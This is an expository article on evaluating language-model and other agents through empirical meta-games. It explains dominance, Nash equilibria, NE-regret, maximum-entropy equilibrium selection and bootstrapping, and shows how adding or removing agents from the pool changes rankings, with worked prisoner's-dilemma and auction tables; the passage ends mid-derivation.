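# Game-theoretic evaluation of language-model agents: meta-games, dominant strategies and the choice of agent pool

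## Games, strategies and the idea of a meta-game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome of one party's decision depends on what others decide. Researchers have begun to use it to evaluate language models, because they now have these models run small shops, trade in simulated marketplaces and set prices against competitors. How well a model does at such a task depends partly on the other agents it deals with.

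In this field, an agent is a complete player: a language model with a fixed prompt, a trained policy (the decision rule that a program has learned), or a rule that someone wrote by hand. Evaluators assemble a set of agents, called the pool, and have them play one another at a base game, such as a negotiation. They record the average results in a table and treat the table as a second game, called the meta-game or empirical game, in which choosing a strategy means choosing an agent. Evaluators use the meta-game to make claims such as "this agent is dominant", but some of these claims reflect only the choice of pool and not the agent itself.

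### Payoffs, strategies and dominance

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number, such as an amount of money, a points total or a share of some goods, that measures what the outcome is worth to the player. A pure strategy is a definite choice. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to pure strategies, and its payoff is the average payoff under those probabilities.

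A player who uses strategy *a* against an opponent who uses *c* receives the payoff *u*(*a*, *c*). Strategy *a* strictly dominates strategy *b* if *u*(*a*, *c*) is greater than *u*(*b*, *c*) for every *c* available to the opponent. It weakly dominates *b* if it never earns less than *b* and earns more against at least one *c*. A dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative against every *c*, so a player who has one does not need to guess what the opponent will do.

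Most games have no dominant strategy, so a player needs a best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, possibly mixed, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by switching alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, and many games have several.

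A game is symmetric if all players choose from the same strategies and the payoffs depend on which strategies meet, whoever is using them. For two players, one table of the row player's payoffs then describes the whole game. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect:

| Row player's payoff | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
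|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, and the only equilibrium is for both players to defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

### From moves to agents

Suppose the two players play ten rounds, and each player's score is the sum of their payoffs. Before the first round, each player chooses a fixed rule that will make all their moves. Always-defect defects in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's previous move.

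Two copies of tit-for-tat cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. Two copies of always-defect earn 10 each. When the two rules meet, always-defect takes 5 in the opening round and tit-for-tat gets nothing; both then defect for nine rounds at 1 point apiece, which makes 14 for always-defect and 9 for tit-for-tat. These four numbers are a complete meta-game:

| Row agent's total over ten rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
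|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 10 |

Neither agent dominates, because each is the best response to itself. Against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat scores 30 and always-defect scores 14. Against always-defect, always-defect scores 10 and tit-for-tat scores 9.

Defection still dominates in a single round, but dominance among moves does not carry over to dominance among agents once some agent in the pool reacts to what it has seen. The one-round argument holds the opponent's move fixed, whereas a comparison of agents holds the opponent's *rule* fixed, and that rule can produce different moves against different agents. Against tit-for-tat, always-defect gains 2 points in the first round and then forgoes 2 points in each of the nine remaining rounds, a net loss of 16.

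Whether one strategy dominates the other depends on the number of rounds, *n*. Against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat earns 3*n* and always-defect earns *n* + 4. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat earns *n* − 1 and always-defect earns *n*. With one round, always-defect strictly dominates. With two, it dominates only weakly, because both strategies earn 6 against tit-for-tat, while always-defect still earns one point more than tit-for-tat against always-defect. With three or more rounds, neither strategy dominates.

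The ten-round table has three equilibria: both players field tit-for-tat, both field always-defect, or both use a mixed strategy that fields tit-for-tat with probability 1/17, which makes the two agents equally good replies. A player who thinks the chance of meeting tit-for-tat is higher than 1 in 17 should field tit-for-tat, because it scores 16 points more than always-defect against tit-for-tat and only 1 point less against always-defect. Adding a third agent could change these results.

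Whether an agent is dominant also depends on how the evaluators define payoff. *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (2020) distinguishes a win-rate matrix, which holds the share of matches that each agent wins, from an evaluation matrix, which can hold the scores themselves. In the ten-round game, always-defect beats tit-for-tat 14 to 9 every time, and each agent draws with its own copy. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, always-defect gets 1 against tit-for-tat, where tit-for-tat gets ½, and ½ against always-defect, where tit-for-tat gets 0. Always-defect is now strictly dominant, although the matches are the same and only the definition of payoff has changed, from points earned to opponents beaten. Winning is what matters for a chess engine, but usually not for a negotiator.

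Real agents are rarely as simple as these two, and an entry in the table may stand for a whole family of strategies. Such an entry is usually called a meta-strategy. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives the example of poker, where the meta-strategies are styles of play such as "aggressive", "tight" and "passive", and the table leaves out the thousands of individual betting decisions. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, count a training algorithm as one meta-strategy, even though runs with different random seeds can produce policies that behave quite differently.

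Agents may also learn during the match. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, build a toy meta-game on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each option pairs a starting rule with a fast or slow way of revising it. The starting rules include tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. An agent that keeps defecting can exploit win-stay, lose-shift. In the equilibrium they find, the agent that starts with win-stay, lose-shift revises its rule, the agent that starts with tit-for-tat keeps its rule, and the two end up cooperating.

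### Who the player is

In a meta-game, a strategy such as tit-for-tat is an option, and the player is whoever chooses which agent to deploy. For example, a firm might pick a model to negotiate with its suppliers, while the suppliers pick models of their own. *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games played in natural language, describes two users, Alice and Bob, who each select a language model from the same pool to represent them and want the highest expected payoff. For bargaining, Alice selects Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob selects Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both long since superseded.

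An agent's payoff can depend on its role in the game as well as on its opponents. In the bargaining games of *GLEE*, human players did considerably worse than the language models when playing as Bob and significantly better when playing as Alice. Li and Wellman assign agents to roles at random, which makes the meta-game symmetric even where the base game is not. This suits someone who expects to play either role, but someone who will only sell needs a payoff table for the seller's role.

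The chooser's payoff can also differ from the agent's score. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) defines a selection game in which a player's pure strategies are the models in its portfolio and its payoff is a net gain that weighs the base-game payoff against the cost of running the model. An agent that earns slightly more in the base game can therefore be the worse choice if it costs more to run.

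This player cannot choose a strategy using scores from a test that each agent takes alone. Such a test ranks tit-for-tat and always-defect in a single order, but the two columns of the table show that tit-for-tat is better against opponents who field tit-for-tat, while always-defect is better against opponents who field always-defect. A longer or harder test would have the same problem. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) make the general point in their survey of the method, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, that judging one player's strategy always requires some assumption about the others' choices. The assumption can be pessimistic (they do their worst) or flattering (they play an equilibrium).

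In some base games, a single number misleads very little. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament of twelve language models over fifty computer-generated betting games for two players. The games were zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The study fitted one strength rating per model. In 41 of the 47 pairs of models that met, the higher-rated model did better on average, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. The ratings also predicted the order of ten models on six new games, including a market and a negotiation, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.95.

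So a single rating per agent can be quite informative. But these ratings came from play between agents, and they predicted results on the new games better than LMArena, a leaderboard of general capability, did. Theory also suggests that a single number is less of a problem in zero-sum games. Li and Wellman point out that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are equally good to play, so an agent's distance from equilibrium may be a sufficient measure of its quality. The game in the tit-for-tat table is not zero-sum. One of its equilibria gives each side 30 and another gives each side 10, and an agent suited to one is unsuited to the other.

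Other studies test whether a language model can find or play an equilibrium itself. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small, 9-billion-parameter model came close to an equilibrium in 34% of unnamed two-by-two payoff tables and 2% of five-by-five ones. Shadarevian and colleagues found that five frontier models broke even against exact equilibrium play in 27 solved games. These tests compare an agent with a mathematical solution of the base game, whereas a meta-game compares it with other agents that somebody might deploy. The analyst computes the equilibrium afterwards from the meta-game's payoff table.

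### Where the method comes from

Textbook game theory starts from a complete description of a game, including every strategy and payoff. Analysts can write this down for card games and simplified models of markets, but not for most situations in which people want to use software agents. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, the method from which the meta-game derives, starts from a simulator instead. The analyst picks some strategies, runs them against one another, and uses the average results as payoffs.

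Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of a game restricted to a chosen set of strategies to a 2000 paper by Armantier and colleagues. The earliest published table of simulated payoffs they could find is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, on agents that bid in an auction to form supply chains. Walsh then joined a group at IBM, and in a 2002 paper they studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three hand-designed strategies. That paper contains the first explicit argument for analysing the equilibria of games estimated by simulation. In *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman (2006) presented the approach as a bridge between game theory and simulation. It was by then called empirical game-theoretic analysis, as it still is.

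Much of the early work grew out of the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games for which independent research groups each wrote an agent. Researchers used simulated payoff tables to study how the entrants' strategies affected one another, which tournament results do not explain by themselves. For example, they used the tables to find out why the 2003 supply-chain contest was prone to bouts of ruinous price cutting.

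The survey's own worked example is small enough to read in full. Three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another by sealed bid, and the winner of each pays what it bid. An agent bids a fixed fraction of what the next good would add to the value of its winnings so far. The pool holds three agents, with fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and Wellman and colleagues simulated every distinct combination 10,000 times. The columns give the fractions that the two opponents use:

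| Agent's fraction | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| 0.5 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| 0.7 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

The lowest bidder, 0.3, earns the most in four of the six columns and is, in the survey's phrase, "not quite dominant". A bid of 0.5 earns more when one opponent bids 0.7 and the other bids at least 0.5. But 0.7 is strictly dominated by both of the other agents. If it is removed from the pool, three columns remain, and 0.3 earns the most in all of them. Whether 0.3 counts as dominant therefore depends on whether the pool includes an agent that nobody has a reason to choose. It also depends on measurement, because the lead of 0.3 against two bidders at 0.5 is a tenth of a point, and how firmly a table supports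 such a lead is a question of estimation.

The survey lists three ways any table of this kind can differ from the situation it models. The simulator may only approximate that situation. The payoffs have sampling error. And the table normally covers a small part of the strategies the simulator would allow. Here it covers three fractions out of infinitely many and leaves out bidders that plan ahead for the later auctions.

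Some later work, much of it at DeepMind, studied trained programs instead of hand-designed rules. In *α-Rank* (2019), the strategies include variants of the Go program AlphaGo, and the payoffs are their win rates against one another. The same scheme applies to language models with little change. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treat each model as a meta-strategy that turns a written description of a bargaining problem into a way of negotiating, and they estimate the meta-game from the deals the models reach.

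## How a meta-game is estimated and solved

The numbers in the table for tit-for-tat and always-defect follow from the rules. For language models, an evaluator has to estimate these numbers from matches, find the equilibria of the resulting table and compare each agent with an equilibrium. Repeating the calculation on resampled data shows how much of the result could be due to chance.

### From a pool to a payoff table

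The evaluator first decides whether one model under two prompts counts as one agent or two. Li and Wellman note that evaluators have the same choice with training algorithms, where a changed setting may or may not count as a new algorithm. The decision affects every later average over the pool because it determines how many entries a family of similar agents has.

The evaluator then lists the profiles, which are the ways to fill the seats of a match with agents from the pool. With *m* agents and *n* seats there are *m*ⁿ ordered assignments. If the game is symmetric, all that matters is how many seats each agent takes, and the number of distinct profiles falls to

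C(*n* + *m* − 1, *n*) = (*n* + *m* − 1)! / (*n*! (*m* − 1)!).

| Agents in the pool | Two seats | Three seats | Four seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 15 | 120 | 680 | 3,060 |
| 30 | 465 | 4,960 | 40,920 |

For 15 agents and four seats, symmetry cuts 50,625 assignments to 3,060 profiles. At 100 matches per profile, that still makes 306,000 four-way conversations.

With the random seating that Li and Wellman use for asymmetric base games, the payoff of agent *a* against agent *c* in a two-seat match becomes

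*u*(*a*, *c*) = ½ [*u*₁(*a*, *c*) + *u*₂(*c*, *a*)],

where *u*₁(*a*, *c*) is what *a* earns in seat 1 with *c* in seat 2, and *u*₂(*c*, *a*) is what *a* earns in seat 2 with *c* in seat 1. An agent that earns 8 in one seat and 2 in the other gets the same entry as an agent that earns 5 in both. In *GLEE*, where Alice and Bob do best to pick different models for bargaining, a table of this kind would hide the difference.

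Each entry is an average over matches, and precision is expensive. In their survey, Wellman and colleagues give a bound that assumes only that payoffs lie in a range of width *r*. To have all *K* entries of the table within *ε* of their true values, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough to play

*r*² ln(2*K*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

matches per profile. Take 15 agents, two seats (so *K* = 225), payoffs from 0 to 10 and *δ* = 0.05. Half a point of accuracy then takes about 1,800 matches per profile, and a tenth of a point takes about 45,500.

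Tighter bounds exist for games whose payoffs vary little, and an evaluator can also correct for luck. In the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, one simulation took seven hours of processor time, and the results depended heavily on random variation in simulated customer demand. Researchers estimated the effect of demand on payoffs and adjusted each result for it, which cut the number of simulations they needed by up to half. A negotiation study could make the same kind of adjustment for random variation in the value of the goods.

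### When there are too many profiles

Checking a candidate equilibrium takes far fewer profiles than filling in the whole table, which has 3,060 profiles in the four-seat game with 15 agents. If every player fields the same agent in the candidate, the evaluator needs that profile and the 14 in which one player switches. If the candidate mixes two agents, the evaluator needs the five profiles made up of only those two and the 52 in which one player uses a different agent while the other three use agents from the mix, for a total of 57.

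Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013), in *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, built a search on this principle to study whether members of a computer network would choose to follow a security protocol. The search solves small games in which every profile already has a payoff estimate and treats each solution as a candidate. It then simulates the possible switches to other strategies. If switching to a strategy outside the small game gains more than a set threshold, the candidate fails, and the search next simulates the missing profiles of the game that includes that strategy. Confirming a candidate requires more samples than the initial check. In the worst case, the search simulates every profile.

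For games with many seats, an analyst can let one simulated player stand for several. A game with 13 seats and 15 agents has about 20 million profiles. The survey describes a "deviation-preserving reduction" to four players, in which each player's payoff is calculated as if that player held one seat and the other three held four each. This requires only 10,200 of the full profiles, and it still tests exactly whether one player would gain by switching agents when all players use the same one. Other equilibria are only approximate. The survey cites work on financial markets with up to 216 traders in which the error was small compared with the models' own variability, but in the worst case the approximation can be arbitrarily bad.

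A third option is to predict the missing payoffs. In the survey's auction example, one might estimate the payoff of bidding a fraction 0.4 against two bidders at 0.3 by averaging the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5. This gives 47.85, whereas 10,000 simulations gave 50.48. The error of 2.63 is large in a table where a tenth of a point can decide the best response. The neighbours of 0.4 are obvious because bidding fractions lie on a line, but it is less clear which language models count as neighbours of an untested one.

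### Scoring agents against a mixture

Let *σ* be a mixture of agents that gives agent *c* the probability *σ*(*c*). In a two-seat game, agent *a* earns on average

*u*(*a*, *σ*) = Σ_*c* *σ*(*c*) *u*(*a*, *c*)

against an opponent drawn from *σ*. The usual scores differ only in the choice of *σ*.

The uniform score gives every agent in the pool the same probability, 1/*m*. In the ten-round table, tit-for-tat scores (30 + 9)/2 = 19.5 and always-defect scores (14 + 10)/2 = 12. Some evaluators average only over the *other* agents. In a pool of two this reverses the order, because it leaves out the 30 that tit-for-tat scores against its own copy. Tit-for-tat then scores 9 and always-defect 14.

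NE-regret, which Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2007 while studying the supply-chain contest, uses an equilibrium mixture *σ*\* instead:

NE-regret(*a*) = *u*(*σ*\*, *σ*\*) − *u*(*a*, *σ*\*).

It measures how much a player loses by using *a* when everyone else follows the equilibrium. Zero is the best possible value, because no strategy earns more against an equilibrium mixture than the mixture itself.

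To find the mixed equilibrium of the ten-round table, let *p* be the probability of tit-for-tat. The two agents must earn the same, or a player would gain by fielding only the better one:

30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*), so 17*p* = 1.

Together with the two pure equilibria, this gives three benchmarks:

| Equilibrium | Payoff to each player | NE-regret of tit-for-tat | NE-regret of always-defect |
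|---|---|---|---|
| All tit-for-tat | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| All always-defect | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/17 tit-for-tat, 16/17 always-defect | 10.24 | 0 | 0 |

The same table of payoffs therefore supports three verdicts: tit-for-tat is much better, always-defect is slightly better, or the two are equally good.

A best-response graph does not require choosing a mixture. It has a node for each agent and an arrow from *a* to *b* when *b* earns the most against *a* (*b* = argmax_*c* *u*(*c*, *a*)). An agent is dominant if every agent, including itself, can point to it. In the ten-round table, each agent points to itself. The graph does not show the size of payoff differences, so the 16-point difference against tit-for-tat looks the same as the 1-point difference against always-defect.

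### The maximum-entropy equilibrium

An evaluator who wants a single ranking has to pick one equilibrium. Li and Wellman use the maximum-entropy equilibrium, the one with the largest value of

*H*(*σ*) = −Σ_*a* *σ*(*a*) log *σ*(*a*).

Entropy is zero when one agent has all the probability and highest when all agents have equal shares. Li and Wellman prefer high entropy because a diverse equilibrium rewards agents that do well against many kinds of rational opponent. To find the equilibrium with the highest entropy, they use an optimisation program with a yes-or-no variable for each agent. The program requires all agents in the mixture to earn the same and agents outside it to earn no more.

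In the ten-round table, both pure equilibria have zero entropy and the mixed one has 0.32 bits, out of a maximum of 1. The rule therefore selects the mixed equilibrium, which is a poor benchmark here. Under it, both sides choose always-defect in 89% of matches, and each player earns 10.24, compared with 30 in another equilibrium. The two agents also tie at zero regret, so the ranking does not distinguish between them.

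The equilibrium is also unstable. When a share *p* of opponents use tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat earns 17*p* − 1 more than always-defect. Tit-for-tat is therefore the better choice when its share is above 1/17, which pushes the share higher, and the worse choice below 1/17, which pushes it lower. Many analysts search for equilibria with replicator dynamics, a procedure that repeatedly shifts probability towards agents that earn more than average. If the search starts from equal shares, it ends with every agent playing tit-for-tat, and if it starts with a tit-for-tat share below 1/17, it ends with every agent playing always-defect. It stays at the mixed equilibrium only if it starts exactly at 1/17. Two analysts with the same payoffs could therefore publish different benchmarks because they used different software.

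Tit-for-tat's share of the mixed equilibrium also moves in the wrong direction, shrinking as the game gets longer. With *n* rounds (*n* ≥ 3), the share is 1/(2*n* − 3), which is 1/3 for three rounds, 1/17 for ten and 1/197 for a hundred. Longer games make tit-for-tat more valuable against its own copy, so a smaller share of it is enough to make the two agents equally good replies. These probabilities balance the payoffs and need not match the proportion of people who would choose each agent.

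Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed the rule in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, under the name Nash averaging, for zero-sum comparisons, where it works better. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a short proof that a symmetric two-player zero-sum game has exactly one maximum-entropy equilibrium. Any mixture of two equilibrium strategies in such a game is also an equilibrium strategy, so these strategies form a convex set, on which entropy has a single maximum. In the ten-round table, a mixture of equilibrium strategies need not be an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat earns 19.5 against an even mixture of the two pure equilibrium strategies, while always-defect earns 12, so the even mixture is not an equilibrium. Li and Wellman acknowledge that the rule need not give a unique answer outside the zero-sum case, but defend it as narrowing the possibilities considerably.

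Real evaluations also require a choice between equilibria. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared their chosen equilibrium with 128 mixed equilibria of one evaluation game built from 17 language models and 500 prompts. Their method starts with players who choose at random, then gradually makes them more sensitive to payoffs and tracks how the equilibrium changes. It tends to favour the equilibrium that is safer for a player unsure of what the others will do. In the ten-round table, it selects the equilibrium in which everyone plays tit-for-tat, where always-defect has a regret of 16. That seems more sensible than the tie, but it depends on the starting point. Liu and colleagues start with an equal share for each distinct agent, counting exact copies as one, so their method still uses a form of equal weighting.

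Any rule for selecting one equilibrium adds an assumption of this kind, so an evaluator should report regret at every equilibrium found, at least when there are few. An ordering that holds at all of them is much stronger evidence than an ordering at a single selected equilibrium.

### Resampling the whole calculation

Errors in the estimated payoffs cause errors in the equilibria. If every entry is within *ε* of its true value, each true equilibrium still appears in the estimated table as an approximate one, in which no player can gain more than 2*ε* by switching. The estimated table can also contain false equilibria. Wellman and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated auction games with three bidders. They found many false equilibria with 100 simulations per profile, and the number fell steadily as they increased the simulations to 1,000.

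Sampling error can also change the benchmark abruptly. Suppose tit-for-tat played noisy matches against always-defect, and its average came out at 10.1 instead of 9. Tit-for-tat would then earn more than always-defect in both columns, so the only equilibrium would be all tit-for-tat. An error of 1.1 points in one entry would have raised tit-for-tat's share of the maximum-entropy equilibrium from 6% to 100%.

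The bootstrap shows how likely such changes are. For each profile, the evaluator samples from the recorded matches with replacement, drawing as many as there were originally. The evaluator then recomputes the averages, solves the new table and scores the agents again. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution for each agent's regret. If several matches use the same bargaining problem, the evaluator should resample problems and keep each problem's matches together, because its difficulty affects all of them.

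An analyst can also keep the original equilibrium fixed and measure the most a player could gain by leaving it in each resampled table. The survey does this for an auction with two bidders and two bidding rules, estimated from 20 simulations per profile. A general error bound guaranteed the payoffs only to within about 5.6 points, which is too loose to be useful. Across 50 resampled tables, the maximum gain averaged 0.24, with an upper 95% limit of 0.72. The game was small enough to calculate the true value, which was 0.01.

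The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from a limited number of matches or training runs. It never samples agents that the evaluator left out, so even if the interval around a regret of zero is narrow, the regret could be large in a slightly different pool.

### Li and Wellman's test on learned negotiators

Li and Wellman applied the full procedure to 17 ways of producing a negotiator. Fourteen were reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error, and three were hand-written rules. Two players took turns proposing how to divide three kinds of goods. Each had private values for the goods, scaled so that the whole pile was worth 10 to either player, and both got nothing if they never agreed. One version of the game allowed ten rounds, with no penalty for delay. The other allowed thirty, with a one-in-eight chance of ending after each round and payoffs that shrank by 6.5%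 per round.

They trained each method with ten random seeds, producing 170 negotiators, and simulated every pairing 20,000 times. To build one meta-game, they drew ten seeds with replacement for each method and treated the method as an equal mixture of the negotiators drawn. They did this a million times, solving for the maximum-entropy equilibrium each time. The resulting intervals reflect random variation between training runs.

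Some of the results, with lower NE-regret being better:

| Method | NE-regret, ten rounds | Uniform score, ten rounds | NE-regret, thirty rounds | Uniform score, thirty rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Search-R-NaD | 0.002 | 6.158 | 0.000 | 6.147 |
| G-Search | 0.010 | 6.215 | 0.005 | 6.078 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 5.977 | 0.045 | 6.121 |
| VA-Search | 0.092 | 6.074 | 0.075 | 6.058 |
| G-Search-IDPPO | 0.480 | 6.088 | 0.450 | 5.820 |
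| FCP | 1.116 | 5.804 | 0.360 | 5.864 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 4.017 | 4.542 | 2.685 |
| Soft | 3.189 | 3.773 | 1.918 | 4.352 |

R-NaD and IDPPO learn by playing against themselves, and FCP learns against partners of varying skill. "Search" means the negotiator looks ahead through possible continuations before it moves. Tough never accepts an offer, and Soft always does.

The same four methods had the lowest NE-regret, in the same order, in both versions. Three of them search during play, and every searching method had lower regret than its counterpart without search. The order by uniform score was different. In the ten-round game, G-Search-IDPPO ranked third by uniform score but eighth by NE-regret, while R-NaD ranked sixth by uniform score but third by NE-regret. Li and Wellman conclude that NE-regret is better at identifying robust methods, because success against weak opponents can distort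 the uniform score.

That conclusion is partly circular. G-Search-R-NaD and G-Search were usually part of the equilibrium mixture, so NE-regret largely measured how well each method negotiated with those two. The uniform score also matters to anyone who expects to meet a wider range of negotiators. The agreement between the two versions is good evidence that the ranking holds when the negotiation rules change, but both versions used the same 17 methods, so it doesn't show that the ranking would hold for a different set of methods.

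Li and Wellman also recorded how often each arrow appeared in the best-response graphs of the resampled games. Several methods, including IDPPO, were often the best response to themselves, which fits earlier findings that self-play produces agents too closely adapted to their own play. This is not always a weakness, since G-Search-R-NaD was its own best response with high probability and still had the lowest regret. In *GLEE*, deals between two users of the same language model were no more or less efficient or fair than deals between users of different models, so this kind of self-adaptation may matter less for general-purpose language models.

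### Which opponents should count

Counting all opponents equally is useful because it requires no theory of what other people will choose. The score is easy to compute and changes only slightly when a payoff changes slightly, whereas an equilibrium can change abruptly. Related methods are still used. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which evaluates language-model agents in ten games, fits a Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each agent one strength and predicts each result from the difference between two agents' strengths. Within a single game's leaderboard, every recorded match has the same weight.

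But equal weights still assume a particular mix of opponents, which depends on who happened to be in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues compare an older Go program, Zen, with two versions of AlphaGo, one playing with a value network and the other with a policy network. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version won every game against Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. If a match against one's own copy counts as a half, the average win rates are 60% for the policy version, 53% for the value version and 37% for Zen. The policy version comes first because it never lost to Zen, although it usually lost to the value version. With win rates as payoffs, the equilibrium mixture is 62.5% value version, 12.5% policy version and 25% Zen. All three programs have zero regret and therefore tie, which is reasonable because each usually beats one of the others and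 loses to the other.

Equal weights can also influence which skills developers improve. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who repeatedly submitted whichever new model would get the highest average-based rating, with test prompts as the opponents. The models specialised increasingly in the skills that the first prompts happened to emphasise. When the developers pursued an equilibrium-based rating instead, their models kept improving across different skills.

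Supporters of equilibrium weights argue that people who choose agents for their own benefit will stop choosing bad ones, so results against bad agents should count for little. The weights then come from the payoffs rather than from the evaluator's list of agents. This argument is strong where choosers are well informed and can switch easily, but weaker where, for example, a firm's suppliers chose a model for its price and have never seen a payoff table. Li and Wellman themselves say that an evaluator with reason to expect opponents with a particular flaw should use a benchmark that reflects it. Wellman, Kim and Duong likewise treat equilibrium as a starting point for predicting behaviour, to be combined with whatever else is known. The argument also does not determine which equilibrium to use when there are several. In the ten-round table, rational choosers could settle on either agent.

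The remaining candidate is the mixture of agents that people deploy. This is the most direct answer for a user who must pick an agent today, because it estimates the payoff that user will get. However, usage shares are hard to observe, and they change as users follow the advice. If 5% of opponents play tit-for-tat, always-defect is the better choice, and users who act on this push the share lower. At 7%, tit-for-tat is better and its share tends to grow. A small error in the survey of users would therefore reverse the recommendation and eventually change which strategy prevails in the population.

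However, the user usually does not need exact shares. The threshold in the ten-round table is 1 in 17, so a rough estimate of 20% is far enough above it to decide the choice. Such a threshold is more useful than any single score because readers can compare it with their own beliefs about opponents. Deployed shares suit a decision a user must make now, while equilibrium weights suit forecasting which options will remain after many users have compared them. The uniform score is best read as a description of the pool.

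A dominant agent would make the dispute unnecessary, because it would do at least as well as every alternative however the opponents are weighted, and it would have zero regret at every equilibrium. Li and Wellman's strongest method was not dominant even within its own pool, because the best response to Soft was Tough, which had the highest regret of all 17 methods in the thirty-round game.

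## What can change when agents are added, removed or copied

Dominance and equilibrium are both defined relative to a pool of agents, so changing the pool can change which agents are dominant and what the equilibria are. Some results still hold after such a change, and short proofs show which ones. Entering the same agent twice under different names adds nothing new to the game, but it can change the order of a leaderboard.

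### What carries over to a different pool

Suppose *a* strictly dominates *b*, so that *u*(*a*, *c*) > *u*(*b*, *c*) for every opponent *c* in the pool. Removing an opponent only removes one of these inequalities, so *a* still dominates *b*. Adding an opponent *d* adds the condition *u*(*a*, *d*) > *u*(*b*, *d*), and we can't tell from the old table whether it holds.

In a pool for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma that contains only always-defect and always-cooperate, always-defect is strictly dominant. Against always-cooperate, always-defect earns 50 and always-cooperate earns 30. Against always-defect, always-defect earns 10 and always-cooperate earns 0. Adding tit-for-tat to the pool removes this dominance, because always-cooperate earns 30 against tit-for-tat and always-defect earns only 14.

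A claim that *a* is dominant in the whole pool can also fail because the newcomer is an alternative to *a* as well as an opponent, and may earn more than *a* against an agent already in the pool. An evaluator therefore has to check both the newcomer's column and its row.

Let *σ* be a mixture that forms an equilibrium when every player uses it, and let *v* = *u*(*σ*, *σ*) be the payoff. Adding an agent *d* preserves this equilibrium exactly when *u*(*d*, *σ*) ≤ *v*. The old agents still earn at most *v* against *σ*, because *σ* doesn't include *d*. A mixture earns the weighted average of what its agents earn, so a player can gain by switching to a mixture that includes *d* only if *d* itself earns more than *v*. If *d* earns *v* + *g*, with *g* > 0, *σ* is only an approximate equilibrium, because a player can gain *g* by switching to *d*.

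If *σ* is an equilibrium, it remains one after the removal of an agent it never uses, because the removal only takes away an option a player could switch to. The removal can also create new equilibria if only a switch to that agent had ruled them out.

A newcomer changes no equilibrium if some agent already in the pool strictly dominates it. The newcomer earns less than that agent against every mixture, so no equilibrium uses it and every old equilibrium remains an equilibrium. The old agents' NE-regret at each equilibrium also stays the same. Their uniform scores can still change, because each agent's average now includes its result against the newcomer.

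### Adding always-cooperate to the ten-round table

With all three agents in the pool, the table is:

| Row agent's total over ten rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect | Against always-cooperate | Uniform score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 10 | 50 | 24.7 |
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

Before the addition, tit-for-tat led always-defect by 19.5 to 12. It now trails by 23 to 24.7, since (30 + 9 + 30)/3 = 23 and (14 + 10 + 50)/3 = 24.7. The old payoffs are unchanged, but always-defect now leads because it scores 50 points against the new agent, which never retaliates.

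All three old equilibria pass the test. When everyone else uses tit-for-tat, always-cooperate earns 30, which equals the equilibrium payoff. When everyone else uses always-defect, it earns 0, below the equilibrium payoff of 10. Against the mixture with 1/17 tit-for-tat, it earns 30/17 ≈ 1.8, below the equilibrium payoff of 10.24.

There are also new equilibria. If the opponent fields always-defect with probability *d*, tit-for-tat earns 9*d* more than always-cooperate, so always-cooperate can belong to an equilibrium only if *d* = 0. Suppose then that opponents field always-cooperate with probability *q* and tit-for-tat otherwise. Both of these agents earn 30, and always-defect earns

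14(1 − *q*) + 50*q* = 14 + 36*q*,

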